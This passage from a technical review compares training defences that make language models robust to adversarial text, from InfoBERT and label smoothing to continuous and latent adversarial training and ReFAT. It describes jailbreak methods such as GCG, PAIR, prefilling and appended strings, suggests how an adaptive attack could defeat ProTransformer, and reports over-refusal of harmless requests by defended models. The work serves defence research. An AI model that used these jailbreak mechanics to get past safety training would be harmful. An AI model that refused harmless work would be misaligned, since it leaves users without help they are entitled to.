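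$$I(T;Y)\;-\;\beta n\sum_{i} I(T_i;X_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{s\in S} I(Z;T_s).$$

*I*(*A*;*B*) is mutual information, which measures how much *A* tells you about *B*. *X*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *n* words, *T*ᵢ is its vector just after the embedding layer, *T* is all these vectors together, *Y* is the label and *Z* is the final layer's vector for the whole sentence. Maximising the term with *Y* amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. The term with β, called the information bottleneck, penalises word vectors for retaining details of the word. The term with α rewards mutual information between the sentence vector and a set *S* of "anchored" words, which the method selects as both useful and stable.

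To find the anchored words, InfoBERT computes how much a small shift in each word's embedding would change the loss. The words with the largest effect are easy targets for an attacker, and those with the smallest are mostly punctuation and filler. InfoBERT discards both groups and keeps, for example, the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. This calculation is the first step of a gradient attack on the embeddings, so InfoBERT does use generic information about perturbations, although it needs no text attack.

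The paper also proves an upper limit on how much label information an attack can destroy. This limit falls as the word vectors keep less information about the words, measured by *I*(*T*ᵢ;*X*ᵢ), but the guarantee is loose because part of the limit is constant. If the embedding layer gives each word a fixed vector, *I*(*T*ᵢ;*X*ᵢ) can fall only when different words share a vector. InfoBERT's training also differs from the theorem because it minimises an estimated upper bound on *I*(*T*ᵢ;*X*ᵢ) rather than the quantity itself.

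#### What do the regularisers do without adversarial training?

Many comparisons run InfoBERT together with adversarial training, but the original paper also tested its two added terms, the regularisers, on their own. The clearest results are for question answering. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary questions and tested it on passages with a distracting sentence inserted, a different type of attack from the word swaps the regularisers were designed for. The regularisers alone raised the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 72.9 to 78.5. FreeLB, a form of continuous adversarial training, reached 76.3, and the two together reached 78.0.

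On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, the regularisers raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2%. Adding adversarial training left it at 36.2%. Random guessing among the three labels would get about 33%, so the improved model was barely better than chance.

The TextFooler results look much stronger, but they probably overstate the gain. On altered sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, ordinary BERT-large scored 0.0%, the regularisers alone 36.7%, FreeLB 46.6%, and both together 50.8%. The team had made these pairs by running TextFooler against an ordinary BERT, then tested the other models on them. An attack tailored to one set of weights often fails on another, so an ordinary BERT retrained from a different random seed would probably also have scored above zero. On texts made against RoBERTa instead, InfoBERT barely beat ordinary BERT, 45.4%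 to 44.9%.

Wang and colleagues instead ran a new attack against each defended model, which is a harder test. Their InfoBERT figure probably includes adversarial training, since they list InfoBERT as an adversarial training method, gave it five gradient steps, and report that it took 3.8 times as long to train as an ordinary model. FreeLB had a smaller average drop than InfoBERT on five of their six main datasets, including SST2. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think the regularisers improve on adversarial training against word swaps and typos.

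### Flooding: holding the training loss near a floor

Fine-tuning normally pushes the training loss towards zero, and by the end the model may be memorising its examples. Flooding, which Ishida and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data, replaces the loss *L* with

$$\tilde L=|L-b|+b,$$

where *b* is a small positive number called the flood level. Suppose *b* is 0.10. A batch with a loss of 0.30 trains as usual, because the formula returns 0.30. A batch with a loss of 0.04 gets a modified loss of 0.16, and the only way to reduce that is to let the original loss rise. The loss ends up hovering around 0.10.

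Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, give an argument for why this should help against attacks. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, and ε the learning rate. If training takes one step down and then one step up, the net change is approximately

$$\theta_{n+1}\approx\theta_{n-1}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\lVert g(\theta_{n-1})\rVert^2 .$$

The two steps nearly cancel, and the remainder moves the weights towards a region where the loss is flat, meaning its gradient is small. The derivation assumes that both steps use the same loss, although successive batches contain different examples.

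A larger problem is that this flatness concerns changes to the weights, while an attacker changes the input. To connect the two, the paper shows that adding random noise to the input embeddings raises the loss least for a Flooding-X model. But random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker searches for the most damaging direction and random noise mostly misses it. In *d* dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length along any given direction, which is under 4% for BERT-base's 768 dimensions.

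Reported accuracy on SST2 rose from 10.8% to 34.9% under TextFooler and from 41.3% to 51.7% under TextBugger. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.1%.

Results depend heavily on *b*, and Liu and colleagues found that even a slight change in it could greatly alter robustness. Flooding-X narrows the choice by checking whether an update based on one batch also lowers the loss on others, and sets *b* near the training loss at which the model begins to overfit. (The paper first defines a negative score on this check as the sign of overfitting, but later describes overfitting as a change from negative to positive.)

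Flooding-X differs from plain flooding only in how it picks *b*, yet plain flooding reached just 26.4% under TextFooler after a search over *b* in steps of 0.01. A search that fine should have found a value about as good as Flooding-X's. Either the search selected for something other than robustness, or results vary a lot between nearly identical settings.

### Label smoothing: training on less certain labels

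Classifiers usually train on hard labels, such as 100% positive and 0% negative. Label smoothing moves part of the target to the other labels. With *K* labels and a smoothing factor α between 0 and 1, the target vector *y* becomes

$$y^{\text{LS}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

For a positive review with α = 0.45 and two labels, the new target is 77.5% positive and 22.5% negative, so training no longer rewards near-certain predictions.

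The adversarial variant gives the whole share α to the label with the lowest current predicted probability. With two labels, this is the wrong label whenever the model's prediction is correct, so the target becomes 55% for the true label and 45% for the wrong one, the same as standard smoothing with α = 0.9. If the prediction is incorrect, the least likely label is the true one, which gets 100%.

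The adversarial variant of label smoothing uses no adversarial inputs. It chooses labels using the model's own scores and doesn't change the text. Standard smoothing doesn't use the scores. Wang and colleagues describe the variant as label smoothing during adversarial training, but they measured its training time at only 1.1 times that of ordinary training, which makes an attack search at every step unlikely.

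In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) tested standard label smoothing (α = 0.45) on BERT with 1,000 sampled SST2 sentences. BAE is a black-box word-swapping attack like TextFooler, but it gets its replacement words from a language model. SemAttack is a white-box attack that uses the attacked model's gradients.

| Attack | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, smoothed |
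|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.38% | 88.92% |
| BAE | 57.11% | 53.42% |
| SemAttack | 86.41% | 54.05% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. The robustness gain depended on the task. Smoothing cut TextFooler's success rate from 88.26% to 77.47% on news topics, but only from 96.5% to 96.15% on SNLI. The gain also tended to be smaller on a new dataset. For models trained on MR and tested on SST2, TextFooler succeeded about 91% of the time with or without smoothing.

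The team also compared values of α using BAE and saw no further improvement above 0.45. If they used that comparison to choose α for the main results, BAE counts as a seen attack in those results.

#### Harder to fool, or harder to search?

The big improvement against SemAttack is a reason for caution, because smoothing may simply have disrupted the attack's gradient search. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so removing weak spots should not mainly hurt the white-box attack. TextFooler still found a successful change for 89% of the sentences that the smoothed model got right, so many weak spots evidently remained.

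Training-time temperature scaling, a related method from Raina and colleagues, divides the model's raw scores by a temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) used *T* = 10 and measured 41.63% accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on SST2, compared with 6.59% for ordinary fine-tuning. PURE later reached only 30.37% on the same dataset and model. Wang and Lin also co-wrote the PURE paper, but the PURE comparison omits temperature scaling.

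The 41.63% may overstate real robustness. At *T* = 10, a two-label model needs a gap of 30 between its raw scores to be 95% confident. If the finished model no longer divides the scores by ten, that same gap gives a probability within about one part in ten trillion of 1. A word swap that cuts the gap to 20 brings the attack closer to success, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the probability is exactly 1 before and after the swap. TextFooler chooses swaps by how much they change that probability, so it has nothing to guide its search.

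Wang and Lin note that extreme confidence can create an "illusion of robustness" of this kind, and present temperature scaling as a remedy. They don't make clear whether the model still divided its scores by ten when it was tested. Letting the attacker rescale the scores would show how much of the gain is real, and the same check would be worth running on label smoothing.

### Why did the original and later results differ?

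Test-set size explains little of the difference in results. Liu and colleagues attacked the full SST2 test set of about 1,800 sentences, as did the PURE comparison. The label-smoothing paper used 1,000 sentences, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points on TextFooler's success rate. The later comparison also found a larger gain than the original.

Training length may better explain the difference in Flooding-X's results. The original model trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on about 67,000 examples. The PURE comparison used 6,920 examples and trained its own models for four epochs. If Flooding-X also trained for four, it processed about 28,000 examples instead of 670,000. Flooding has no effect until the loss falls to *b*, and in the original SST2 run robustness began to rise steeply only at the seventh epoch, so a short training run may involve little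 flooding. However, Wang and colleagues write that they kept each rival method's default settings, so their Flooding-X model may have trained for longer.

Results also vary within the same research group. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, which trained for four epochs, Flooding-X with BERT scored 11.64% on SST2 under TextFooler, 5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. In the PURE comparison, it scored 4.12%, 2 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The dataset, model and attack were the same, so a single figure for this method is unreliable without repeated training runs. Label smoothing was more consistent, with its adversarial variant gaining 9 points in the benchmark and 12 in the PURE comparison.

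Attack settings can affect accuracy more than any of these defences. On SIQA, a set of common-sense questions, Wang and Lin measured 57.98% accuracy under TextFooler for an undefended RoBERTa-base, while the PURE paper reports 3.68% for an undefended BERT-base. TextFooler made about 16 queries per question in Wang and Lin's tests and 42 in the PURE paper's. RoBERTa was only about one point more robust than BERT on SST2, so the different models are unlikely to explain the 54-point gap. Wang and Lin probably allowed TextFooler to change the questions much less, although both papers cite the same earlier study for their settings.

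### MVP: keeping the word-prediction head

Ordinary fine-tuning discards the part of BERT that predicts missing words, called its head, and adds a classifier whose weights start out random. Model-tuning via prompts (MVP), which Raman and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the original head. It adds a short template to the input, such as "It was ___" after a film review, and compares how strongly the model predicts "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The probability of label *y* is

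$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot h)},$$

where *h* is the final hidden representation at the blank and *w*ᵧ is the head's pre-trained vector for the word that stands for label *y*. Fine-tuning then adjusts the whole model as usual.

Raman and colleagues found that MVP resisted word substitutions better than an added classifier did, even without adversarial training. They attributed the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning to the classifier's random starting weights and to the mismatch between predicting words and predicting labels. MVP needs no attack information unless someone chooses the template and label words by their results under attack.

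The PURE comparison doesn't include MVP, and Wang and Lin leave prompt-based defences to future work. MVP offers little that is new for chat models, because they answer by predicting words and so already keep their pre-trained head during fine-tuning.

### ProTransformer: a robust average inside attention

For each token, the attention step in a layer computes a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors *v*ⱼ, with weights *a*ⱼ that add up to 1. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that this average is the vector *z* that minimises

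$$\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2 .$$

Because the distances are squared, one far-off token can pull the average a long way. ProTransformer replaces the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. One version stops growing altogether beyond a distance γ. The model then starts from the ordinary average and repeatedly recomputes it as

$$z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j-z\rVert}-\frac1\gamma,\;0\right).$$

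Tokens far from the current average get less weight, and those more than γ away get none. Suppose three equally weighted tokens have the values 0, 1 and 11, and γ is 8. The ordinary average is 4. One update moves it to 1.15. The token at 11 is now more than 8 away, so it gets no weight in later updates. After three updates the result is 0.91.

Three updates are usually enough. They multiply the number of basic operations in attention by about 3.5. The new step can be added to an existing model without further training, so ProTransformer isn't strictly a training constraint.

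Hou and colleagues report that ProTransformer improved performance under TextFooler by 19.5% for BERT and 11.4% for RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They also report gains for larger models that generate text. LLaMA performed 17.8% better under attacks on the prompt's wording, and Vicuna, an early chat model, performed 10.4% better on average against jailbreaks that append a meaningless string. The PURE comparison does not include ProTransformer.

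The method relies on the attacker's tokens being outliers, but a well-chosen synonym may not be an outlier, and a legitimate but decisive word such as "not" might be. ProTransformer also takes the weights *a*ⱼ as given, although they depend on the altered text. If a long appended string attracts more than half of the attention, the robust average can end up close to the attacker's tokens and treat the original request as the outlier. An adaptive attack could try to cause this, or keep its changes within the distance γ.

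### What do tests on newer decoder models add?

The figures above for InfoBERT, Flooding-X and label smoothing come from encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters and are now mostly of historical interest. Wang and Lin considered adding the decoders Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B to their benchmark but left them out because they had lower clean accuracy than BERT and related models.

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, tested a new constraint on decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. At each training step, their method (LfU) adds small extra components to the model and moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss. It then compares the hidden representations *h* of the original model with those of the damaged copy, *h*′, and penalises the difference:

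$$L_{\text{LfU}}=L+\frac{\lambda}{mK}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\lVert h_{l,t}-h'_{l,t}\rVert^2 .$$

Here *L* is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *m* is the number of output tokens, *K* is the number of layers and λ weights the penalty. The extra components can be LoRA weights or one vector per layer that shifts the hidden representations. Each training step took three times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning when the components were LoRA weights, and 1.7 times as long when they were vectors.

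LfU made models less sensitive to changes in their input. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with LfU on school mathematics problems and tested on them with five prompt wordings, the standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings was 92.1% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. When Nam and colleagues added random noise to the input embeddings, LfU kept the hidden representations closer to their original directions than any rival method did, including one that trains on such noise.

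Neither test involved an attacker. ChatGPT wrote the five wordings, and nobody searched for one that would make the model fail. The noise was random, and in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions only about 1/64 of a random shift's length lies along the worst direction. The noise test also measured how similar the representations were, not whether the answers stayed correct.

Nam and colleagues tested harmful requests, but did not disguise them as a jailbreak would. On three sets of these requests, models trained to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers 2.7%, 3.0% and 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.4%, 4.0% and 0.0% for models trained with LfU. LfU's much larger safety gains appeared only after an attacker had retrained the model on harmful examples, which changes the weights rather than the input. Running TextFooler or a jailbreak search against an LfU model would show whether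 its stability under noise extends to adversarial inputs.

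## Can perturbing a model's internals during training cover unlisted attacks?

Random noise rarely points in the direction that damages a model most. Continuous and latent adversarial training use the model's gradients to find that direction, then train the model to give the right output despite the change. These methods don't need a list of text attacks, because every edit to a text reaches the later layers as a change in vectors. If a model gives the right output for all vector changes up to a certain size, it resists every edit that causes a change within that limit, whether a typo or a synonym.

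Suppose *f* is the model's computation up to layer *l*, and *g* is the rest. Training then aims for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where δ is a perturbation of the vectors at layer *l*, which is the embedding layer in continuous adversarial training and a later one in latent adversarial training.

The choice of ε and *l* still relies on assumptions about attacks. For example, an appended string adds new token vectors without changing the original embeddings, so it isn't a small shift of those embeddings. By a later layer, attention has mixed the string into the vectors of the tokens that follow it, so the attack can appear there as a shift. Whether that shift is smaller than ε depends on the model and the attack.

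### FreeLB: the worst nearby embeddings

The usual way to find a damaging δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert}\right).$$

The search moves a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the new perturbation is longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to length ε. Suppose ε is 0.4, α is 0.2, the current perturbation is (0.3, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), so the step leads to (0.42, 0.16), which has length 0.45. PGD then shortens it to (0.37, 0.14).

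Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, but standard PGD training uses only the final perturbation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the perturbations from every step. For each batch, it starts from a small random perturbation of the embeddings and takes *K* steps. Every backward pass also yields the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over the *K* steps, then updates the weights once. The model therefore trains on *K* perturbed versions of each sentence with about as much computation as one search.

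Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

They also argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can alter only text, because most possible vectors don't correspond to any text. That would be true if perturbations had no size limit. With a limit of ε, the perturbations used in training don't include swapping a word for a synonym whose embedding is more than ε away, even though a human would accept the swap.

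Wang and colleagues compared PURE with PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, a 2021 variant that sets perturbation limits for each token. All three had a larger average drop than PURE on each of the six main datasets, and none did better than adversarial label smoothing on SST2.

### Continuous adversarial training for chat models

A chat model has no single correct label to protect, so training searches for perturbations that produce the kind of answer the attacker wants. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CAT. Each training example has a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *ŷ* and a safe answer *y*, which in the experiments was always the same short refusal.

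1. The inner search takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ of the request's embeddings that makes *ŷ* most likely. It may shift each token by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model.
2. With δ fixed, training adjusts the weights to make the refusal *y* more likely (the "toward" loss) and the harmful answer *ŷ* less likely (the "away" loss).
3. Training also raises the likelihood of good answers to harmless requests, without any perturbation. Otherwise the model could satisfy the other two losses by refusing everything.

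Together, the three losses are

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where *x*ᵤ and *y*ᵤ are a harmless request and its answer.

A second version, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It measures how much more likely the perturbed model is to produce the refusal than the harmful answer, compares this with the same measure for the original model, and trains the difference towards a fixed target. Once the difference reaches the target, training stops pushing the model towards refusal.

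The main advantage over earlier methods is speed. R2D2, one such adversarial training method for chat models, uses GCG, a white-box attack that searches for a harmful string to append. On one GPU, a single R2D2 update took 1,568 seconds, while a CAT or CAPO update took 3.2 seconds, though on a batch a quarter of the size.

#### Does robustness carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The three columns after the training method give attack success rates, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

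| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |

CAT made GCG much less successful, even though its training included no text attacks. It did little or nothing against PAIR on these two models. The PAIR result fits the assumption about size, since a rewritten request can be far from the original in embedding space. CAPO resisted PAIR well, but the Mistral version refused about a third of the harmless requests, and its score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation out of 10, fell from 6.7 to 5.3.

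In a matched control, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO but without the inner search, and it became no more robust, which is evidence that the perturbations contribute to robustness. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

These models can also learn to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands, and the R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B answered only 42.5% of harmless requests phrased the same way, compared with 97.5% for the CAT version. R2D2 refused the command "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models were similarly sensitive to the phrasing of both harmful and harmless requests. Many standard benchmarks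 miss this problem because they leave out the chat formatting that triggers the refusals.

#### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest examples

CAT averages the loss over training examples, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence. WARDEN, an information-theoretic method from May 2026, gives them more. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with the worst reweighting of the examples that stays within a set distance of equal weights. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The part of the resulting loss that depends on the model is

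$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big).$$

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. With τ = 10, the hardest example gets 33% of the weight, and with τ = 1 it gets 95%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut the rate for CAT from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another version cut it to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness. WARDEN also improved MixAT, which adds text attacks to continuous training.

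The four kinds of attack were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They didn't include PAIR, the attack CAT had done worst against. WARDEN also leaves the search for perturbations unchanged, so it can make the model better at resisting the perturbations that search finds but cannot extend training to a new kind.

### Why should embedding perturbations help against text attacks?

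Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a much simpler model, a linear transformer with one attention layer and without the softmax function that real transformers use to turn attention scores into weights. The model learns from examples in its prompt, which contains *N* pairs of a vector *x* and a number *y* that follow a hidden linear rule, then a new *x* for which the model must predict *y*.

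The attacker shifts the last *M* examples by up to ρ each, as a stand-in for a jailbreak that appends tokens. Training perturbs only the embeddings, by up to ε. Fu and Wang prove that the model's expected error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. A larger ε lowers this limit, so training on embedding perturbations can protect against changes to the input itself.

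The setting of this result differs greatly from that of a chat model. The attacker in the theorem shifts continuous numbers and doesn't have to choose real tokens. The proof also requires a particular starting point for training, embeddings with no more dimensions than the input, and a simplified loss that lies above the true one. Lowering the upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error, and the O(1) term remains however large ε becomes.

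That constant may obscure how much usefulness a model loses in becoming robust. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

#### Testing the theory on chat models

The limit is lowest when the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models against six attacks. The table shows GCG's success rate and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

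| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

The losses of usefulness are large, and Mistral-7B's are extreme. ER-CAT recovered much of the loss on Vicuna but made it worse on Llama-3.1.

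The experiment is weak evidence for the theory. ER-CAT gave the adversarial losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and this difference alone could explain the better answers from Vicuna and Mistral. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang also kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so they did not test their main prediction about ε.

### Latent adversarial training

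In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) moved the perturbations to a hidden layer. They reasoned that later layers represent text in more compressed and abstract ways, so a failure that is hard to trigger by searching through texts may be easy to trigger by shifting a hidden representation. Real attackers in their setting cannot reach the hidden layers, so the perturbations stand in for any texts that might have a similar effect.

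The search can also produce hidden representations that no text would. This lets training cover attacks that nobody has found, but some of the training may go to failures that can't happen. Casper and colleagues limit this problem by keeping each perturbed value within the range found in the current batch.

Their results were much stronger for images than for text. They tested an image classifier against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack for many versions of the model. Latent training improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than training on perturbed images did. Most of the versions trained on perturbed images became easier to fool with these attacks.

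Casper and colleagues trained the text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 during training and tested the model on adversarial texts written by people. The improvement was only 1.1% larger than with perturbed embeddings. They chose the layer partly for its performance under attack, and if they measured that performance with the test attacks, those attacks don't count as unseen.

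#### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

Casper and colleagues used untargeted perturbations, which make the correct output less likely. For a chat model, such a perturbation can succeed by making the model write nonsense, which is not a jailbreak. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted perturbations, which make a given harmful answer more likely:

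$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big).$$

The model is then trained to refuse despite δ, with the same toward and away losses as in CAT. Targeted training needs examples of harmful answers, so it assumes more about the attacker's goal, but no more about the attack method. In a direct comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

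Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, and only at the request's tokens. For Llama-3-8B, they combined latent and embedding perturbations. Their matched control, refusal training, used the toward and away losses without perturbation.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | No extra training | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
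| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, AutoPrompt is another search for tokens, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with sample dialogues. Under four of these five attacks, refusal training alone accounts for most of the gain. Under PAIR, however, refusal training made the model easier to attack, and only the perturbations helped.

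The model lost little usefulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. They also estimate that, in some cases, most of the successful attacks their automated judge counted were mistakes, so small differences between low success rates mean little.

#### How large a shift, and in which layers?

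Sheshadri and colleagues chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 after trying alternatives, and searched for a suitable limit on perturbation size in each experiment. A later reimplementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a maximum perturbation length of 6. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a length of 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral but 15 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 became more robust as the length increased to 15, but beyond that it became slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests.

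A suitable size for one model may therefore be ten times too small for another, so developers have to tune it for each model.

### Why isn't it enough to defend the last token?

Latent training also has to cover the right tokens. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that protecting only the last token's vector is not enough in general, even though a classifier built on a decoder reads its label from that token.

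Their July 2026 method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains a small correction to the hidden representations *h* at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The correction changes *h* only along the few directions spanned by the rows of *R*, which makes the defence "low-rank". *W* and *b* determine the new values along those directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the defence has 0.0066% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

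Suppose an attack shifts the vectors of the last *k* tokens by Δₜ, and the correction repairs only the last one, at position *T*. In the next layer, attention computes a new vector for position *T* from all the tokens before it. The resulting error is at least

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1}\alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\,\Delta_t\Big\rVert-E_{\text{attn}}-E_T,$$

where α is the attention weight on each token and *W*ᵥ is the matrix that turns its vector into a value. The two subtracted terms allow for changes in the attention weights and for imperfect repair of the last token.

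For example, suppose nine earlier tokens each have an attention weight of 0.1, and the attack shifts all their value vectors by 1 in the same direction. If the attention weights stay the same, the last token's attention output moves by 0.9, even after a perfect repair one layer earlier. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack gets through, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel, and the formula gives no information when the subtracted terms are larger than the sum.

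A second theorem limits the error if one shared correction repairs every attacked token accurately. In tests with GCG on film reviews, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 reduced the attack success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 61% to 26%. Applying the correction in a late layer worked badly, perhaps because the attack had already spread by then.

LAT-ReFT also saves computing time by searching for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. Together, the changes reduced computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with full latent training. The table shows attack success rates on film reviews.

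| Model | Attack | No defence | Full latent training | CAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 97% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random tokens | 93% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GCG | 99% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Random tokens | 98% | 6% | 3% | 38% |

On Qwen, appending random tokens defeated LAT-ReFT more often than GCG, a gradient search, did. GCG should be the stronger attack, so the 26% figure underestimates how vulnerable the model is. LAT-ReFT is also less attack-agnostic than it looks, because correcting the last 20 tokens relies on the attacker adding text at the end, though He and colleagues report some protection against text added elsewhere.

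### ReFAT: removing the sign of a harmful request

ReFAT replaces the search for a perturbation with a calculation. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, build on earlier evidence that one direction in a chat model's hidden representations largely determines whether it refuses. They find this refusal feature at each layer by subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones:

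$$r=\text{mean}\,h(x_{\text{harmful}})-\text{mean}\,h(x_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Removing the feature means deleting the component of *h* along *r*. In their analysis of attacks, Yu and colleagues also add back the average component for harmless requests. If *h* is (3, 2), *r* points along (1, 0) and harmless requests average −1 in that direction, the result is (−1, 2). This makes the model less likely to treat the request as harmful.

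They found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks all shift representations partly in this direction. When they restored the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, all four attacks succeeded far less often. This drop is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the attacks depend on the shift.

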